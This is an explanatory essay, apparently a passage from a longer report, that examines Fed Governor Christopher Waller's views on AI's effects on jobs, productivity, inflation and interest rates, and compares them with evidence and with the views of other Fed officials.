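Even when layoffs happen, it can be hard to tell whether AI caused them. Two weeks after Waller spoke at Amazon's second headquarters, the company announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had said in June that AI would shrink Amazon's corporate workforce, but he said AI was not really behind these cuts, at least not yet.

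In the question session, Waller warned that job losses would show up before new jobs. The evidence through mid-2026 supports a milder version of that warning. The early losses are mostly jobs that young people were never offered, which are much harder to see than layoffs. Someone who would have become a programmer but takes a warehouse job instead is not counted as a displaced worker. Unemployment insurance also does little for such people, because it generally requires a previous job.

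### Does AI democratize expertise?

Good evidence supports Waller's view that AI can help nonexperts perform better. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,200 customer support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies. Agents with access to it resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained about 30 percent, while the best agents gained little.

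AI does not always help the weakest performers most. In an experiment with small-business owners in Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues found that AI advice raised the results of owners who were already doing well by about 15 percent and lowered those of struggling owners by about 8 percent. A support agent can usually tell whether a suggested reply answers the customer's question, but a business owner needs judgment to decide which advice to follow, and the AI may not supply it.

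Even when AI makes beginners much better at a job, employers may not want more of them. If every new agent handles 30 percent more calls and the number of calls stays the same, the call center needs about 23 percent fewer new agents. Employment of young customer service workers has fallen in the ADP data, even though some of the best evidence for Waller's idea comes from customer service.

The Stanford economists suggest that AI's effect on employment depends on the kind of knowledge a job requires. Codified knowledge can be written down and taught from a textbook, and AI models learn from text. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, such as knowing which customer complaints signal a serious fault. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), reports that employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge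 and rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge. New graduates often have mainly codified knowledge to offer, and AI has made that knowledge easier to obtain.

They also used data from Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, on whether people in each line of work mostly delegate whole tasks to Claude or work through tasks with it. Young workers' employment fell where delegation was common, but there was no such pattern where people mostly worked with Claude.

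In *Expertise* (2025), David Autor and Neil Thompson offer a way to reconcile these findings. If a machine takes over the easy parts of a job, the remaining work needs more skill, so fewer people can do it and pay tends to rise, as happened to accounting clerks when computers took over routine calculation. If a machine takes over the hard parts, more people qualify and pay tends to fall, as it did for inventory clerks. AI does the hard part for Waller's nurse with a diagnostic tool, and the easy part for a junior programmer whose simple coding tasks it takes over.

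So far, experts show little sign of losing their premium. Employment of experienced workers in exposed occupations has grown, and base pay has changed little at any age. That could change as AI improves. Firms that hire few beginners may also run short of experienced workers in ten years, because they pick up tacit knowledge on the job.

### Productivity without inflation

Waller said that sustained productivity growth above 2 percent would tend to support rising real incomes "without inflation pressure". The reasoning runs through unit labor cost, which is what an employer pays in wages to produce one unit of output:

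*unit labor cost = hourly pay ÷ output per hour*

Suppose a worker earns $40 an hour and makes 20 units in that hour, so each unit costs $2 in wages. If pay rises 4 percent to $41.60 and output stays the same, the cost per unit also rises 4 percent, to $2.08. If output rises 2 percent to 20.4 units, the cost per unit rises only about 2 percent, to $2.04. If prices follow costs, inflation is then 2 percent, the Fed's target, and the worker can buy about 2 percent more than before.

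Workers can gain even if productivity grows more slowly than Waller's 2 percent threshold. With productivity growth of 1 percent and inflation still at 2 percent, pay could rise 3 percent a year, and workers would gain 1 percent after inflation. Waller's threshold makes sense because hourly pay was growing by a little under 4 percent a year when he spoke. The calculation assumes that pay keeps up with productivity, which it has not fully done in recent decades.

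Waller said productivity had grown more slowly over the past few years than over the past decade or several decades. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures support the comparison with several decades, since productivity grew about 1.8 percent a year from late 2019 to mid-2025, compared with 2.1 percent since 1947. But it grew only 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019, and recent growth looks slower than in the past decade mainly if the count starts around the sharp fall of 2022. The Bureau later reported annualized growth of almost 5 percent for the third quarter of 2025, which had ended two weeks before the speech, but only about 2 percent over the full year to that quarter.

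By September 2026, the San Francisco Fed economist Huiyu Li was describing growth as productivity-driven, in an outlook titled *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026). That does not mean AI had made workers much more efficient, because output per hour also rises when firms buy more equipment, and a data center boom adds a great deal of capital. In the textbook model, with capital's share at one third, 3 percent more capital per worker raises output per worker by about 1 percent with no improvement in technology.

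Economists try to isolate the rest with total factor productivity, the *A* in that model. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026), in *Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation*, note that it has grown at close to its historical average rate even as AI investment has surged.

Estimates of AI's direct contribution to productivity are modest. In late 2025, Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that generative AI saved workers about 1.6 percent of all working hours. They calculated that this could have raised labor productivity by up to 1.3 percent since ChatGPT's release, or a little over 0.4 percent a year. The estimate relies on workers' reports of time saved and assumes that they used the time to produce more. AI has improved a great deal since then, so its contribution in late 2026 may well be larger.

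Inflation has so far moved in the opposite direction from what Waller hoped. Fed Vice Chair Philip Jefferson said in November 2026 that spending on data centers and computing equipment was pushing up demand and inflation, and that productivity gains might lower price pressure only "in the future" (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*). The Fed's policy rate was then between 3.75 and 4 percent, and Schneider reported that a quarter-point increase was expected in December. In another speech, Jefferson called both the timing and the size of the gains uncertain (EconoTimes, 2026, *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure*).

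Waller's claim about sustained productivity growth could still hold, but he left out an earlier effect on prices. Before AI makes anything cheaper, companies compete for chips, electricity and construction workers, which pushes prices up. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan build this sequence into an economic model and find that the Fed can fight the resulting inflation with little effect on how fast firms adopt AI. They also find that since early 2023, banks' lending commitments to industries supplying the AI buildout had grown about 6 percent more than commitments to other borrowers, although the interest rates those industries paid had risen by 0.4 percentage points more.

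### Time that GDP misses

AI can lower GDP while making people better off, a slightly stronger claim than Waller's point about saved leisure time. If a family pays a travel agent $100 to plan a vacation, GDP includes the $100. If an AI agent plans the trip as part of a subscription the family already has, GDP no longer includes that $100, though the family is better off.

Economists can estimate the missing value by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give something up. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson did this for generative AI and found an average of $98 a month. Across about 82 million American users, that came to roughly $97 billion for 2024, many times what the companies earned from the technology. But this was only about 0.3 percent of US GDP, so including all of it in the official figures would have made little difference to the productivity numbers Waller saw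 in October 2025.

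## How was the speech received, and how did Waller's view develop?

### The coverage

News outlets gave very different impressions of the speech, depending on which part they used. Bloomberg's *Fed's Waller Says No Doubt AI Will Boost GDP, National Income* (2025) came out before Waller spoke and relied on his prepared text. In a passage about measuring the gains from AI, Waller had written that he had "no doubt" AI would raise GDP and national income, but that many of its benefits might lie outside the market. The headline used only the first point, which is a modest claim because GDP rises in most years and Waller gave no figure. Bloomberg's article made clear that he only hoped for faster productivity growth.

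American Banker led with Waller's closing line about letting the disruption occur, and also quoted his warning in the question session that job losses would come first. It slightly overstated his conclusion. Waller had asked policymakers to trust that the long-run benefits would exceed the costs, but it reported that the benefits would "far outweigh" them.

investingLive took its headline from the question session alone, and joked that AI could replace most central bankers without much disruption. RISMedia (2025), a real estate trade outlet, reported that Waller expected the democratization of expertise to hurt college-educated workers. He had actually made two separate points, that experts would lose their rents and that businesses expected AI to affect graduates' jobs most. The connection is plausible, but Waller did not make it.

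Waller made his most worrying remark of the day off script, so anyone who read only the prepared text missed it. That may be why Yardeni Research's March 2026 table, *Fed Officials on AI*, labels him a "techno-optimist" and lists his speech under growth rather than labor. The label fits his long-run view better than his view of the next few years.

No economist seems to have published a reply that names the speech. The closest thing to a debate was the next morning in New York, when members of the Council on Foreign Relations questioned Waller about it.

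### What he told the Council on Foreign Relations

Waller's speech at the Council was mainly about the puzzle that GDP was growing at a solid pace while the economy had created hardly any jobs since May. In the prepared text, *Cutting rates in the face of conflicting data* (2025), he gave AI as one reason the labor market might weaken further, and called it "a short-term risk" that should bring benefits in the long run.

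Waller's main example was Walmart, the largest private employer in the United States, which expected solid sales growth but planned to keep its headcount flat for three years as AI replaced or changed various jobs. If sales grew 4 percent a year, the same number of workers would be handling about 12 percent more sales after three years. Such a plan would not require layoffs, but the company would not add jobs as it grew, as it once would have. Waller added that AI was much less common at smaller firms, which account for a large share of the economy, so he was unsure how much it would reduce overall demand for labor.

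In a footnote, Waller rejected the idea that output was growing without new jobs because AI had raised productivity. He thought it was too soon for AI to have had much effect on productivity across the economy, and he argued that when technology makes workers more productive, firms want more of them. That argument is hard to reconcile with Walmart's plan. The two could be compatible if Walmart's savings eventually create jobs at other companies, but that would take time, and the Fed had to set interest rates in two weeks.

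Mark Rosen, an investor in the audience, pointed out that many forecasters expected AI to reduce jobs in the long run too. Waller replied that the long-run effect depended on whether AI caused a single drop in demand for labor or also slowed employment growth afterward.

Suppose an economy has 100 million jobs and normally adds 1 percent a year. AI then eliminates 3 million jobs at once. If growth resumes at 1 percent, employment is back to 100 million in about three years, although it remains 3 percent below where it would have been. If employment stops growing, there are still 97 million jobs after ten years, 12 percent fewer than there would have been.

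Waller said that, as a policymaker, he could do nothing about slower growth of that kind, and that a half-percentage-point rate cut would not overcome a sharp structural drop. In an ordinary recession, people put off buying cars and the carmaker lays off workers. Lower interest rates make car loans cheaper, sales recover, and the carmaker needs the same kind of workers again. But if a call center has replaced its staff with AI, the AI can also answer the extra calls when business picks up, so the call center doesn't need to rehire.

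A large enough rate cut might still create jobs elsewhere by getting people to spend more. But former call center workers may not be qualified for those jobs. Employers would then compete for the people who are, pushing up wages and prices. Governor Lisa Cook similarly warned in February 2026 that the Fed's normal tools might not relieve unemployment caused by AI "without also increasing inflationary pressure", according to Stocktwits.

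Tom Keene, the Bloomberg host who chaired the event, asked whether AI would repeat the experience of Americans whose jobs had gone to China. Waller answered that total employment had grown ever since the China shock, because information technology created millions of jobs while manufacturing lost them. Employment was eventually much higher, though it fell sharply in the 2008 recession. But total employment doesn't measure what happened to the people who lost factory jobs, which is why the economists who met Warsh a year later used the same episode as a warning.

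### How his view changed

In November 2025 Waller told economists in London that companies had been neither hiring nor firing four to six weeks earlier, but that executives were now starting to plan layoffs. The Star's *Waller calls on Fed to cut rates as layoff risks rise* (2025) quotes him as saying that this "could be AI-related" but could also have many other causes.

He also said that some businesses were freezing recruitment to pay for their AI investment, according to investingLive's *Federal Reserve Waller Q&A now*. These businesses are hiring less because of AI, but AI may not yet be doing the work that new employees would have done. If the investment disappoints, they may have to start hiring again.

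Waller was more definite in December, when he told a meeting of chief executives organized by Yale that job growth was close to zero and that "AI is stalling hiring", Fortune reported. He also wanted the Fed to keep lowering its policy rate toward 3 percent.

Waller thought the policy rate was still half a point to a full point above neutral, the level that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. He wanted the Fed to stop holding back a weak labor market, not to stimulate the economy, so his position was consistent with what he had said in October about interest rates and structural change. If he was right about where neutral was, lowering the rate toward it would be sensible even if AI had caused part of the weakness.

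In January 2026 the Fed paused after three interest rate cuts, and Waller dissented because he wanted a fourth. He explained his vote in *Labor Market Data* (2026), a speech on 23 February, and did not blame AI for the weak job market. He stressed the risk of a substantial downturn in employment and the limited risk of higher inflation. The official count showed only 181,000 new jobs in all of 2025, and he expected later revisions to show a loss instead. By his count, that would make 2025 only the third year since 1945 in which employment fell for reasons unrelated to a recession.

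January's figures were better, with 130,000 new jobs, but nearly 125,000 of them were in health care and social assistance. Waller called the choice between another rate cut and a pause close to a coin flip.

In remarks the same day, he said companies were still trying to work out whether AI would reduce their need for workers or let them move people to other tasks, according to newswire headlines on Metals Mine (2026). He also said firms were starting to shed workers after hiring too many. This account was more tentative about AI's role than the one he gave in December, and it included a cause unrelated to AI.

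The next day, at a Boston Fed conference, Waller said, "I'm not a doom and gloomer". He did not expect AI to do everything and leave people "working the drive-through window at McDonald's", Derby reported for Reuters. He said AI might be "unsettling" for workers, but people would control it and manage the risk, as they always do.

Waller also compared AI to the automated teller machine (ATM), which he said had moved bank tellers to more valuable work rather than eliminating them. According to Banking Dive, he argued that the biggest gains had come when banks reorganized around the machines, and that AI would be similar.

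The ATM is a better example than the saddlemaker, because researchers have studied what happened to tellers' jobs. The economist James Bessen found that the average urban branch needed about 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened 43 percent more of them in cities, and the total number of tellers held up. But that total has fallen by more than a third since 2010, as customers have moved to banking on their phones. Waller's comparison is reassuring only if AI turns out to be more like the ATM, which took over part of the teller's job, than like phone banking, which removed much of the reason to visit a branch.

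Between October and February, Waller changed his mind several times about how much AI was affecting hiring. He remained confident that the long-run outcome would be good, despite the weak labor market of 2025.

### Barr, Cook and Warsh

Michael Barr shares some of Waller's optimism, saying in his February 2026 speech that innovation had led to broadly shared gains in the longer run. But he takes the bad outcomes more seriously than Waller does, including a "jobless boom" in which much of the population can't find work. In September 2026 he said AI had not yet materially affected the labor market, but that governments and businesses should prepare now, as Campbell reported in *Barr: 'now is the time' to prepare for AI-driven job losses* (2026).

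The case for preparing early depends on how long the preparation takes. A state that wants to retrain large numbers of office workers has to find teachers, design courses and persuade employers to accept the qualifications. If it waits until unemployment figures prove that AI is destroying jobs, the help may come years late. If it starts early, it may spend money training people for the wrong jobs, since, as Waller said, nobody knows which jobs are coming. More generous unemployment insurance would avoid that problem, because nobody would have to guess which jobs will grow.

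Cook's view of AI and jobs is similar to Waller's, though their speeches differ in tone. In February 2026 she said AI could bring the most significant reorganization of work in generations, and that displacement might come before job creation, which would raise unemployment for a time. She saw early signs in weaker demand for coders and higher unemployment among recent graduates. With overall unemployment at 4.3 percent, though, she thought it was too early to see an effect in the whole economy, according to investingLive. Waller had described a similar order of events, and both doubted that interest rates could solve the problem. The main difference is that Cook made the risk of unemployment a central part of her prepared speech, while Waller gave his strongest warning in answer to a question.

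Kevin Warsh was more hopeful about growth than any of them. In November 2026 he told a conference at the San Francisco Fed that AI could "supercharge idea generation" and keep growth well above its long-run average. He called it "SI", for super intelligence, the term an executive order by President Trump requires federal agencies to use. His argument resembles the distinction Waller drew about jobs. If AI makes an office 10 percent more efficient, output rises once and then grows at its old rate, but if AI helps scientists make more discoveries every year, output can keep growing faster.

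Warsh also spent more time on the dangers than he had in earlier speeches, Rugaber reported. He accepted that AI could cause widespread job losses, and said Fed staff had begun to study different scenarios. He also described a danger that Waller's speech had left out, in which investors lose faith in the returns from AI, share prices fall, the economy slows and unemployment rises. The Fed would be better equipped for that kind of unemployment, because lower interest rates can help when spending slumps.

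### Does AI call for lower interest rates?

In October 2025 Waller hoped that AI would raise incomes without adding to inflation. Warsh had gone further in earlier speeches, suggesting that AI might therefore let the Fed lower interest rates. If higher productivity holds prices down, the Fed has less inflation to fight. Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, set out the same reasoning in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality of Monetary Policy Today?*, but added, "At least that's the theory."

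Other officials disagreed. Barr said in February 2026 that the AI boom was "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates". Bloomberg's *Fed Officials Say AI Productivity Boost Could Raise Neutral Rate* (2026) noted that such views put officials at odds with the Trump administration and with Warsh, then its nominee for chairman.

One objection is that the spending on AI comes before the savings. Cook said in May 2026 that demand from AI investment seemed to be raising the prices of chips, software, electricity, water and construction labor. Companies had announced about $1.5 trillion of data center plans, so she expected the pressure to last, according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026). By November the pressure had reached consumers, and smartphone prices had just risen at their fastest pace on record. Many members of the Fed's rate-setting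 committee had signaled support for further rate increases. Rugaber noted that Warsh did not mention inflation in his San Francisco speech.

Raising rates may not slow the AI buildout much. Jerome Powell, then the Fed chairman, said in October 2025 that AI investment was not "particularly interest rate sensitive", according to Yardeni Research. A company that expects enormous profits from a data center will probably still build it if its loan costs half a point more, but the same increase may well lead a family to decide against buying a house. If the Fed has to offset inflation from AI, much of the burden could fall on borrowers who have nothing to do with AI.

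The other objection is that AI could raise the neutral rate, the interest rate that keeps the economy in balance. This objection would apply even after AI had started to lower costs. If AI makes investment more profitable, companies want to borrow more, and households that expect higher incomes may save less. Both changes would push the neutral rate up. Vice Chair Philip Jefferson said in November 2026 that AI could raise interest rates over time for this reason, even if inflation fell.

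If the Fed's rate is 3.75 percent and the neutral rate is 3 percent, the Fed's rate restrains the economy. If AI has pushed the neutral rate up to 4.25 percent, the same Fed rate stimulates the economy, and a Fed still using the old estimate would unintentionally add to inflation. Officials may not notice the change for some time because nobody can observe the neutral rate directly.

Lower inflation and a higher neutral rate can also partly offset each other. *The Fed's Wait-and-See Approach to AI Can't Last* (2025), a column published by Advisor Perspectives, considers a case in which AI matters as much as electric power did, raising annual productivity growth by perhaps one percentage point for decades. The column argues that the Fed should then cut its rate, but by less than inflation falls. For example, if inflation drops from 3 to 2 percent and the inflation-adjusted neutral rate rises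 from 1 to 1.5 percent, the nominal neutral rate falls from 4 to 3.5 percent. On this reasoning, Warsh could be right that rates should eventually come down, and Jefferson could also be right that AI pushes them up.

Cook said that AI investment might raise the neutral rate temporarily but that its long-term effect was uncertain, partly because AI could change how income is distributed. Rich households save a larger share of their income. If most of the gains went to them, there would be more savings to lend, which would push interest rates back down.

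Waller has accepted parts of both sides' arguments. At the Council, he said the neutral rate he cared about was the return on safe, liquid government debt, not "the return on AI". The return on government debt depends on the supply of US debt and global demand for it. On this view, profitable data centers don't by themselves mean the Fed should set a higher interest rate. But the two returns are connected, because investors who can earn more by lending to data center builders will want a higher return on government debt too. By February 2026, according to Metals Mine's headlines, Waller was saying the neutral rate was probably rising if productivity was. That weakens the argument for rate cuts that he made in October and December, when he put the neutral rate at about 3 percent.

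So far the evidence favors Barr, Cook and Jefferson on the timing. Prices rose first, although tariffs and the Iran war also contributed to inflation in 2026. Whether AI will lower inflation later is still unknown.

### The people who lose in the meantime

The most obvious objection to Waller's advice is that the people harmed by the disruption may never benefit from it. A 58-year-old who loses a job to AI and never finds another as good will get little comfort from higher national income in 2040.

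Council members put versions of this to him. Keene asked whether the gains would go to a narrow group. Waller said that historically the gains from technology had spread, but as evidence he said only that employment had kept growing since 1950, which doesn't show who received the gains.

Ginger Cutler, another member, then asked how inequality fitted with Waller's reassuring account of employment, citing his own figures that the bottom 60 percent of earners do 45 percent of the country's spending but hold only 15 percent of its wealth. Waller repeated the saddlemaker example and acknowledged that inequality had grown for 40 or 50 years, but said that his one instrument, the interest rate, could not fix it. He said he could consider such differences and perhaps lean one way or the other, but that the Fed had drawn criticism for doing that under its previous policy framework.

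This is a largely accurate description of the Fed's powers but a weaker defense of the speech, because Waller had addressed his advice to "policymakers" in general, and Congress has the tools that the Fed lacks. Barr has the same limited tools as Waller, but he devoted a whole speech to AI and inequality in November 2026 (Barr 2026).
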